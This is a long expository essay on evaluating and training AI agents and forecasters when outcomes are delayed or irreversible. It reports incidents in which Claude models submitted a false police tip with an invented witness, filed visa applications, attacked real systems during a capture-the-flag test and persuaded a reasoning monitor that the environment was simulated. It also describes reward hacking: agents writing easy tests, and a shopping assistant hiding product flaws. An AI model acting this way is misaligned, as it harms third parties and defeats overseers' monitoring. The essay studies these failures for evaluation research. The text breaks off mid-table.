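Some systems let an agent return to an earlier state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an earlier checkpoint while keeping what the agent learned from the failed attempt. This works for files and programs that the system controls, but *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was especially rare. Restoring a saved file can also erase changes a colleague made in the meantime, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show in *Can You Undo It?*

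### The same task with and without undo

To test whether agents respond to irreversibility, a benchmark could keep the request the same and change only whether the action can be undone. Zhai and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the tools available for a task, so an evaluator could do this by changing only the tools.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) separates the effect of irreversibility from the difficulty of the task for simulated robots that learn by trial and error. In one task, a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table and can't reach anything that falls. A matching version adds a shelf that catches falling objects within the arm's reach. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object lost rose from 10% to 95% for robots that had to learn without resets. With the shelf, it stayed at zero, although objects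 left the table just as often. These results don't show whether a language-model agent would become more careful after reading that an action was permanent.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing that. They told 13 of the earlier models that an action could be undone, rather than that it was permanent, and gave them a tool to restore the record. Several models that had held back then acted more often. When both matching records were visible and the request also included another, unambiguous action, the rate at which four models acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points.

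As the earlier example of a reversal fee showed, acting at once can be sensible if mistakes are cheap to reverse. But the user has to learn about the doubt in time to reverse them. When the search had reported a second record, 11 of the 12 models that acted mentioned another match in at most half of those runs. This gave the user little chance to benefit from the undo tool that these models relied on.

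The experiment compared behaviour only when two records matched, so the increase could reflect a general willingness to act rather than a better response to ambiguity. It also changed the tool's description and added the restore tool at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. It included none of the newer models, and no user could reply to a disclosure and ask the agent to reverse the action.

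A fuller comparison would run every request in four versions:

| | Permanent action | Action that can be undone cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| One matching record | Act | Act |
| Two matching records | Look further or ask before acting | Ask first, or act and tell the user at once |

The evaluator would confirm that the undo tool restored the earlier state, and would give the simulated user enough information to resolve the ambiguity. The evaluator would also need to penalize questions and delays as well as mistakes, and record whether the agent told the user about any doubt while the action could still be undone. None of the language-model benchmarks described here makes this full comparison, so they can't yet show whether an agent holds back because the action is permanent or because it is cautious about everything.

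## Records from deployment: the delay between a decision and its known outcome

A benchmark designer can examine an agent's tool calls as soon as a run ends, but a company whose agents work on live websites may have millions of such records and little reason to open most of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what the AI developer found when it looked. Its Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on websites, worked around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching pages. Most of this happened during tests, but the websites were real, and nobody could withdraw a form once a model had sent it.

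### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 pm, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

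Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police had not known about the tip because the notification had gone to a spam folder and no officer had read it. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

Feedback in this case was delayed mostly because nobody had yet read the transcript. The transcript alone showed that the model had invented a witness, so a reviewer could have graded the decision the same night, without knowing how the police would respond. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the late discovery to the order of the company's review, which began in July with cybersecurity tests and ended with the tests the company considered less risky.

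Anthropic describes the impact of these actions as minimal. Novaknown replies that the police's spam filter and review rules kept it minimal, rather than anything Anthropic had built. Both can be right. A score based on harm would give almost no penalty to this tip, or to later ones like it, until one reached a detective.

On the day it found the tip, Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced it and added a check for future tests. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

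In a related test, the company told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times the model submitted the form anyway, because it misjudged the commitment time and expected another confirmation page. Payment law fixes when an order becomes final, but a web page may not make clear which click is the last, so an agent that intends to stop can still commit by accident.

### Other late discoveries

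The delay was even longer in some other cases:

| Action | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde's cryptocurrency transfer | 20–22 February 2026 | 22 February | 22 February |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| 20 visa applications | One in May 2026, 19 in August | By early October | Early October |
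| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |

The visa applications went through a public US State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that officials had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity, and Novaknown adds that all 20 were incomplete. If someone had noticed the May application within a few weeks, the company might have changed its tests before August and prevented the other 19.

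The January break-in took place during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the real internet. Anthropic said in a September assessment that it found the break-in late because an earlier search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and had disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator. One of them contained the break-in, a fourth incident that was by then at least six months old.

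It then searched much more widely, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how much a search misses. A search that missed a third of all such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. The chance would be higher if the known incidents were easier to find than the unknown ones, which seems likely. Anthropic published these results on 9 September and found the police tip, a milder kind of error, 19 days later.

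The company also revised its assessment of incidents it had already found. In July it called the break-ins closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward this belief despite considerable evidence against it. A developer who had used the July assessment as a training label would have had to correct the label six weeks later.

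An internal research model stopped its attack immediately after identifying its target as real. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking in most of the re-runs. The incident log records a good decision, but the re-runs suggest that it was partly luck. A deployment record normally shows only one of the things an agent might have done, and re-running the agent in a closed copy of the situation is one of the few ways to see the others.

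### How often it happens

A list of incidents rarely includes how many times an incident could have happened. One false tip might have come from a hundred visits to pages with forms, or from a hundred thousand.

Even with a total, the choice of denominator can greatly change the rate. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts it searched. The fourth incident brought the count to seven runs, or one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack a real target when it has the chance, since most of those transcripts probably offered no such chance.

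A test at the UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to a usable rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. This rate is specific to the model and the test, so it would be a poor estimate for an agent that pays invoices.

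Records of ordinary use contain many actions but little information about how they turned out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action, though they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

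The researchers could not say how many of the 8,000 were mistakes. They saw each call without the steps before and after it, and could not tell whether a financial trade had been executed or only simulated. Their sample also gives extra weight to work that takes many calls, such as programming, which accounted for nearly half of the total. The share of irreversible actions could be quite different in sales or finance. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but this figure does not measure how often that person stopped an error.

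More reporting would help with part of the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026), the October disclosures led the White House to demand incident reporting and corrective action. But companies can report only the errors they detect, and those they miss are unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most worrying of the break-ins, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 systems installed it, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Undetected errors may therefore include those the agent explains most convincingly.

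### When the first results mislead

Even if every outcome will eventually become known, an evaluator who scores only the cases resolved so far can reach the wrong conclusion, because some kinds of outcome arrive sooner than others. This is *early-resolution bias*.

Take 100 questions, each asking whether a different company will announce a merger this year. Thirty resolve Yes, spread evenly through the year, because an announcement settles the question at once. The other 70 can resolve No only when the year ends. By mid-year, 15 questions have resolved, and all 15 are Yes. One forecaster always says 0.3, which is the true frequency, and another always says 0.9. Their average Brier scores are:

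| Date of scoring | Resolved questions | Always 0.3 | Always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-year | 15 Yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Year's end | 30 Yes, 70 No | 0.21 | 0.57 |

More data do not help until the last day. Nearly twice as many questions have resolved by late December as by mid-year, but the scores are exactly the same. The usual statistical checks would make the wrong forecaster's lead look certain, because each forecaster's score is the same on every resolved question and the standard error is therefore zero.

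Fixed weights within each question, as on Metaculus, do not remove this bias, which affects forecasts whether or not they can be revised. Training on the mid-year scores would teach either kind of system to forecast 0.9.

With agents, the bias can go in either direction. Errors found only at a yearly audit make an agent's early record look too good. An agent that answers customers may look worse than it is, because angry customers write back at once and satisfied ones may never write.

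### ForecastBench's preliminary board

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models scored above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By 13 April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below it, according to Good Judgment.

The cause probably differs from that in the merger example. The preliminary board uses only dataset questions, which resolve on schedule whether the answer is Yes or No, so Yes answers are not counted sooner. But short questions resolve before long ones, so a model that is good at one-week forecasts and mediocre at longer ones will start high and fall, even without luck. Luck probably played a part too, since whoever leads a board based on few results is likely to have been fortunate, and Good Judgment itself attributes the reversal to noise in a small sample. The fall did not show that AI systems were far behind, given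 the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity in July.

Bastani and colleagues introduced the 50-day wait for the main leaderboard after finding that they needed about that many days of predictions to estimate performance reliably. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on the leaderboard on 20 October. A new round of 500 questions begins every two weeks, so a model that joins every round has entered four by its fiftieth day.

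The wait leaves little time for the longer questions to resolve. By day 50, 30-day questions have resolved for the first two of those four rounds. The round of 28 September 2025 included questions about a swimming record on 28 October, riots in the Philippines up to 27 December, and expected inflation a year ahead. Fifty days after that round began, only the swimming question of these three had an answer. A model's place on the main leaderboard is therefore less noisy than its place on the preliminary one, but at first it is still weak evidence of skill over a year or more.

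### Scoring cases of the same age

The simplest remedy is to allow every case the same amount of time for its outcome to become known. An evaluator chooses a waiting period, leaves out cases newer than that, and scores the rest together, using only what was known about each by the end of its waiting period. Paleka and colleagues' rule for choosing backtest questions follows the same principle.

In the merger example, the questions all opened on 1 January, so the evaluator would have to wait until the year ended or ask about a shorter period. If the forecasters had also given the probability of a merger by 30 June, the evaluator could score all 100 answers at mid-year, with 15 Yes and 85 No. Scoring the full-year forecasts against these half-year results would be a mistake. A full-year forecast of 0.15 would score 0.1275 and beat the correct forecast of 0.3, which would score 0.15. By the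 end of the year their order would have reversed, with the forecast of 0.15 scoring 0.2325 and the forecast of 0.3 scoring 0.21.

For agents, the method treats any error that has not surfaced by the end of the waiting period as if it had not happened. Given the dates above, an evaluator using a 60-day period would have counted the police tip as harmless, and one using a six-month period would have missed the January break-in. Waiting longer catches more errors but makes the results older. With a six-month period, an evaluator working in December can score only what the agent did up to June, and the company may have replaced the model since then.

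### Modelling the delay

Advertisers cannot wait that long. They pay for clicks and want to know which ones lead to sales, but a customer may buy days or weeks after clicking. Discarding recent clicks wastes the newest data, and counting them as failures makes new advertisements look worse than they are. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, instead jointly estimates the probability p that a click will eventually lead to a sale and the rate λ at which those sales arrive. Both may depend on what is known about the customer and the advertisement.

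The method records, for each click, either how long the sale took or how long the advertiser has waited without one. It then looks for the values of p and λ that make the whole record most likely. The contribution of each click is:

- a sale after d days: p × λ × exp(−λd)
- no sale after t days: (1 − p) + p × exp(−λt)

The second line adds the probabilities of the two reasons a sale may be missing, which are that the customer will never buy or that they will buy later. If p is 10% and sales take five days on average (λ = 0.2 per day), a click with no sale after one day still has an 8.3% chance of leading to one. After ten days, the chance is 1.5%.

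Chapelle wanted to train a model that predicts sales, but an evaluator can use the same reasoning to score forecasts. In the merger example, announcements come evenly through the year, so half of the eventual Yes answers should have arrived by mid-year. A question that resolves Yes with probability p therefore has a p/2 chance of having done so by then. The most likely value of p satisfies p/2 = 15/100, which gives 0.3. Each of the 85 open questions has a 17.6% chance of still resolving Yes. If the evaluator scores each open question as both a Yes and a No, and weights the two scores by their chances, the forecasters' overall scores at mid-year are 0.21 and 0.57, exactly the same as their year-end scores.

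This works only because the evaluator knows how the delays are distributed. Someone who assumed that 90% of the Yes answers had already arrived would estimate p at 16.7% and could not detect the mistake from the count of 15. Chapelle assumes that delays follow an exponential curve, in which a sale that is still pending has the same chance of arriving each day. He also assumes that, given the known characteristics, the time since a click is unrelated to whether or when that customer will buy.

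Both assumptions fit shoppers better than agents. The police tip was almost certain to go undiscovered until Anthropic's review reached that group of tests, when discovery became very likely. Reviews find errors in batches whose timing depends on the reviewers, so a model can't predict future delays well from past ones unless it also includes the review schedule.

### Scoring the first prediction and the later ones

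*Delayed Labelling Evaluation for Data Streams* (Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, 2020) covers systems that keep learning while they wait for results. Researchers often test such a system by asking for a prediction just before revealing the answer. This hides the effect of delay, because the system may have learned from many other cases since it first had to respond.

Their method, continuous re-evaluation, takes these steps:

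- The system makes a first prediction when the case arrives, and the evaluator stores it.
- While the result is pending, the system learns from other cases and periodically makes new predictions for this one, which the evaluator also stores.
- When the result arrives, the evaluator scores every stored prediction against it, and the system can then learn from it.
- The evaluator groups the scores by when the system made each prediction, to see whether accuracy improved during the wait.

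Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant an 8% chance of default in January. By June it has learned from other borrowers who defaulted, and it puts the same applicant at 12%. In December the applicant defaults. The January prediction has a Brier score of 0.846 and the June one 0.774. The lender had already granted the loan by June, so only the January score measures the prediction behind that decision. The improvement reflects what the model has learned since, which may help with the next applicant. Revisions in the Metaculus Cup usually respond to news about the question itself, whereas here the facts about the applicant may not have changed.

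The method scores a prediction only once its label arrives and does not estimate missing results, so a case whose label never arrives never enters the average. At mid-year, it would still score only the 15 merger questions that had resolved Yes. An evaluator therefore has to combine it with one of the other methods, for example by including only applicants whose loans are all at least a year old.

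### Errors that nobody will report

None of these methods can detect an error that would never come to light on its own. Equal-age scoring counts such an error as a success, and so would Chapelle's model, which would treat it like a customer who was never going to buy. To estimate how many such errors there are, an evaluator can draw irreversible actions at random and have reviewers read the full record of each, whether or not anyone has complained. If reviewers checked 300 of the 8,000 irreversible calls in Anthropic's sample and found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 1%, which still allows for up to 80 errors among the 8,000.

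Such an audit depends on whether the reviewers can recognise an error. The agent's account may mislead them, as it misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic showed separate copies of that model each tool result from the incident by itself, without the earlier reasoning, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Reviewers might therefore do better to judge what the agent saw and did before reading its explanation.

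## Training experiments: what models learn from fixed forecasts and late outcomes

An evaluator can wait a year for an outcome, but a developer training a forecaster needs thousands quickly. Most developers therefore train on backtests, where the outcomes are already known. But this mainly trains the model to give one good answer on a date someone else picked.

### One round of training

*Future-as-Label* describes a typical procedure, which the company Lightning Rod Labs used to train the model Qwen3-32B:

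- The trainer picks an information date, and software uses the news published by then to write a yes-or-no question about a later event.
- The model reads the question and the news, and reasons its way to a probability four separate times.
- Another model, which can read later news, decides whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts.
- The trainer gives each probability a log score and subtracts the average of the four.
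- An update to the weights makes the reasoning behind above-average scores more likely, and the reasoning behind below-average scores less likely.

Nobody grades the reasoning itself. Comparing forecasts of the same question removes some of the luck, because an upset lowers all four scores together.

The usual algorithm for the last two steps is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its standard form also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which biases forecasts. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model answers 10% once and 30% once. Measured by the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better, the 30% answer differs from the pair's average as follows:

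| Outcome | Chance | Difference | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 20% | +0.16 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 80% | −0.04 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.6 |

Without the division, the two answers do equally well on average, as they should, because each is ten percentage points from the truth. The division makes a narrow loss count as much as a clear win, so the model learns to prefer 10%.

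Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. A model they trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for one trained without it. Ye and colleagues prove that the division can also distort forecasts on questions with more than two answers. In their training runs, it worsened the probability scores, but the top answer was correct about as often, so an evaluator who counted only correct answers would have missed the problem.

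*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), an earlier paper by three members of Turtel's group, uses a method that seems open to a similar bias. The method ranks pairs of forecasts by how close they came to the outcome and trains the model on the ranking. In the example, the 10% answer would rank higher in four comparisons out of five.

### Results on past questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, each with one randomly chosen forecast date. A larger run added about 100,000 questions written by software. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes would have let it learn the answers. The best version combined seven forecasts for each test question.

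Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports the result on Metaculus' Baseline scale, where a forecast of 50% scores 0.

| Experiment | Test questions | Before training | After training | Larger or leading model, not trained this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
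| Turtel and colleagues (Brier, lower is better) | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| *Future-as-Label* (Brier, lower is better) | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Mantic (Baseline, higher is better) | Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2025 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Slightly below 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Training clearly helped in all three cases, but some of the gain may come from learning how rarely the events in such questions happen. About 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). If the 293 questions were typical, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the larger model. The trained model scored better, so it had learned more than the base rate. In Mantic's test, a constant forecast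 of 18.8%, the share of Yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored only 22.3.

The information available to the model also affected how much it gained. Mantic collected research on each question in advance and put it in the prompt. The model gained seven points with this research and a tool for describing when an event might happen, compared with three points without them.

Some of Mantic's training questions, which ran from August 2024 to December 2025, came after its test questions had resolved. A training prompt from autumn 2025 could therefore mention a spring event that a test question had asked about. The effect may be small, since the reward on each question only measures how good one probability was. Turtel and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* removed the risk by testing only on questions dated after the training period.

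Turtel and colleagues also guarded against early-resolution bias by testing only on questions whose scheduled close had passed. They describe this filter for the test questions but not for the training questions. If the training set contained too many early Yes answers, the model would have learned to overestimate the probability of such events and scored worse on the test, which would have reduced the measured gain.

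All the results in the table are backtests. Turtel and colleagues also report that the trained model's bets would have made $52 on $433 of purchases in a simulation at past prices. Almost all of this profit came from questions with market probabilities between 40% and 60%. The model's forecasts scored much worse than the market's, which had a Brier score of 0.151.

There is much less evidence from live forecasting. Lightning Rod Labs' trained model, Foresight-32B, ranked first for sports on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. But sports have frequent results and plentiful statistics, so this ranking is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts politics or business. Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, but it did so with ordinary models, before any of this training.

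### Making questions from the news

Prediction markets don't supply enough questions for large training runs, and most of their questions have yes-or-no answers. A model can get half of those right with bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion weights, on these questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

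OpenForecaster gives one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its score is

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong

Suppose the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. If it reports 5%, its expected score is 0.05², or 0.0025. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0, so the score barely rewards looking for a good guess. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

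They fixed this by adding one point for every correct answer. The same guess then scores 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its true probability for the answer it gives. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and the answers became more accurate. Rewarding only correct answers was worse, because the model became so overconfident that it would have scored better by reporting a probability of zero every time.

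In a backtest on 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better probability score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger, but it answered correctly less often than several large models. To avoid leaks, the developers gave it only news from at least a month before each question's resolution. This makes the test stricter, but it also means that the model was never trained to use reports from the final month.

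More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer in their wording or background. A model trained with these leaks left in became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the prompt. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work, lists the need for careful question selection among its main findings.

The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve 1,499 generated questions, and a human expert checked 100 of them. Two had the wrong answer and another two should have had no answer. If 2% of a training set's labels were reversed at random, a model would learn to forecast about 3% for events that happen 1% of the time (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02). The error is negligible for an event with a 40% chance, but it matters for rare disasters, where a forecast of 3% could lead someone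 to spend three times as much as they should on protection.

### Learning when to stop

In the experiments so far, someone else set the forecast date and the model answered once. The reward did not depend on whether the model would notice a later report or should have waited for one.

To teach the model when to commit, training would have to let it choose the date and also penalize delay, as in early classification of time series. A reward for the final forecast alone would encourage waiting, as last-forecast scoring does.

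Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, train a smaller version of this choice. Their model can make up to three web searches and read pages before it submits a probability p, but everything it finds has to predate a fixed cutoff. It should note its current probability at each step. The reward ignores those notes and depends only on the submitted forecast:

- 1 − (p − y)² for a forecast, where y is the outcome
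- 0.55 for no forecast

Training reduced the average number of search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25, partly because the model stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing useful. The model therefore learned something about when to stop searching, but it could not learn when to wait for events, because waiting never gave it access to news from after the cutoff.

The reward also trained the model to almost never decline. A forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever the outcome, while declining earns 0.55, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. This is harmless in forecasting, where the model can express ignorance by answering 50%. An agent deciding whether to make a payment has no such middle option, and a similar reward could train it to act when it should refuse.

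Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat four leading models on 265 questions, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Training brought the model's stated probabilities closer to how often events happened, but answering 50% to every question would still have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The test was hard because the researchers chose questions on which the market was undecided and hid the market price from the models. The market itself scored 0.189.

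*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the decision to commit. It trains agents in a simulator that can calculate exactly how likely each answer is, given the evidence found so far. The reward favours gathering more evidence while several answers are still possible, and answering once they are not. It therefore scores each decision on the information available at the time, without waiting for an outcome. Real events don't come with a correct probability, so to use the method on a question about an election, a trainer would have to substitute an estimate, and the agent would learn the estimate's errors.

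### Several forecasts of the same event

Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet scores a series of forecasts of each event against the final outcome. The researchers used it to train the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from *Forecast-Dojo*, with 3,965 pairs of event and date, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The Brier scores again run from 0 to 2, and lower is better:

| Version of the model | Brier score |
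|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates, keeping notes between them | 0.630 |
| Trained on several dates, starting again each time | 0.626 |

Training on several dates gave better forecasts than training on a single date, but the best version does not retain its earlier answer, so it judges the question afresh each time instead of revising. The gain was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks from settlement and 0.017 when it was less than three days away. Training on a series of forecasts therefore seems to have improved the model's fixed forecasts, especially when little was known.

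The comparison doesn't show what caused the benefit. Both versions used the same amount of computation per training step, but one was trained on nearly four times as many different situations. The benefit may come from that variety, in which case more events with one date each might have worked as well.

Keeping notes did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for each date covers only that date's forecast. Suppose the model notes on 1 March that a court ruling is due on 20 March, and on 21 March uses that note to find the result. The good score on 21 March rewards the search and the new forecast, but not the decision to write the note. A trainer could credit notes with the scores of later forecasts, as reinforcement learning normally does with actions whose benefits come later, but Ye and colleagues leave this for future work.

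They also tested how much of the trained model's improvement came from finding better articles and how much from making better use of them. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then gave each set to several models that could not search. Each of these models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. Given the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. In ForecastGym, by contrast, models fell behind the market mainly because they missed public information. Outcome training may therefore help less with finding information, which is the larger problem there.

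### Targets that arrive sooner

A market price is available at once and depends less on luck than a single outcome does. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading and used the current price as the correct answer, so none of the events had to resolve first.

Levy first tested how much luck in the outcomes interferes with training. He took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained one model on the correct answers. For a second model, he treated each answer as a percentage chance and set the target with a single random draw, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of a target of 100 and otherwise had a target of 0. The second model learned almost as well as the first in one run, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for its formatting.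 Training on outcomes can work, but with few questions the result depends heavily on chance.

A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on market prices, came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that it learned to imitate the market, but not that its forecasts were more accurate, because the test also used prices instead of outcomes. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty surpassing them, and recommend using outcomes as well. One method they describe accepts any forecast in a range between the market forecast and the outcome. For example, if the market forecast is 60% and the event happens, it accepts forecasts from 60% to 75%.

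Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, combine the two for company takeovers. Their training target mixes the outcome of a deal with the probability that the share price implies seven days after the forecast. If S is the current price, S⁺ the value if the deal succeeds and S⁻ the value if it fails, the implied probability is

(S − S⁻) / (S⁺ − S⁻).

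If a share trades at $48, with an offer of $50 and a likely price of $40 without the deal, the market price implies an 80% chance that the deal closes. The price a week later reflects news that the model has not seen, so the model has to anticipate it. Training on the later price is close to temporal-difference learning, except that the later forecast comes from the market instead of the model.

The system also learns from hindsight through written analyses. For each training deal, a model that knows the result writes an analysis as of an earlier date, stressing the evidence that deserved the most weight, and the forecaster learns to produce similar analyses. On 404 later deals, the system scored 0.151, compared with 0.199 for the market-implied probabilities and 0.183 for the same system without the guidance from hindsight.

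These Brier scores give successful and failed deals equal total weight, although about 84% of deals succeed. This weighting makes the score improper, because someone who knows only that 84% of deals succeed would get the best expected score by saying 50%. The market may therefore have scored worse partly because its probabilities reflected the high success rate. It is also unclear how much hindsight helps, because an analyst who knows that a deal collapsed will find warning signs in the file, including some that appear just as often in deals that go through.

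### A prompt that matched the crowd

Metaculus tested crowd forecasts as another immediate substitute for outcomes. It used software to search for a GPT-4.1 prompt whose forecasts came as close as possible to those of the Metaculus crowd. The resulting prompt came closer than the original, but in the live fall 2025 bot tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original, over about 350 questions.

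The difference of 1.95 points would be twice its standard error only if the gap between the two bots varied by less than about 18 points from question to question (one standard deviation). The result is therefore a warning, but not firm proof that the new prompt was worse. Metaculus lists several possible explanations and has tested none of them:

- Some crowd forecasts were out of date when the software used them, so a prompt that responded to fresh news would have looked wrong.
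- The crowd's forecast is an opinion, and a prompt can learn to reproduce opinions without getting better at predicting facts.
- The software judged single answers, while the tournament bot combined several.
- The questions used to tune the prompt may not have resembled those in the tournament.

A survey of the same tournament weakly supports the general concern. Among the winners, developers who checked their bots against the crowd tended to score lower, though the correlation (−0.32) could be due to chance.

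The experiment changed a prompt, not a model's weights, so it doesn't directly test Levy's method. But it shows the risk in his evaluation, because the crowd-matching prompt also looked like an improvement until Metaculus scored it against real outcomes.

### When the model can influence the verdict

Outcomes are a safe target for most forecasters because a forecast rarely changes the outcome it predicts, such as who wins an election. But an assistant or agent can influence both what happens and what people think of it. Two papers from 2025 address this problem, and they seem to recommend judging an action at opposite times.

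Liang and colleagues' *RLHS* concerns assistants trained on human ratings. A person who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. In the main example, a shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers by hiding or misstating what a product lacked. Satisfaction rose, but customers' purchases served them worse.

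Their remedy is to simulate the consequences before asking for a rating. The customer, played by a language model during training, "buys" the product, finds out whether it has the required feature, and only then rates the advice. Assistants trained on these later ratings were more truthful and more useful, and an experiment with people had results in the same direction. The trainer doesn't have to wait for real outcomes, but the method can catch only what the simulation shows. If the simulation ends on delivery day, an assistant can still get a good rating for recommending a product that breaks after a year.

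Farquhar and colleagues' *MONA* concerns agents that work in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for all the reward that follows, so an agent may learn to set up a trick that increases its reward later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, and its programs passed more often but were correct less often.

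MONA stops later rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. If r is the reward at each step, γ the discount factor, and A an overseer's approval of action a in situation s, the two methods maximise:

- ordinary training: r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …
- MONA: r_t + A(s_t, a_t)

The overseer approves a step if it seems to be part of a good plan, without seeing how the step turned out. Writing easy tests then brings no extra reward when the program passes them. The formula resembles the temporal-difference target, with the overseer's judgment in place of a value learned from results. This replacement removes the incentive to set up a trick, but the agent also gets no credit for a good step whose value the overseer can't foresee. It may therefore never learn strategies better than those the overseer would recognise.

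The two methods protect against different mistakes:

| Behaviour | Judged at once | Judged by simulated consequences | Judged by the later reward |
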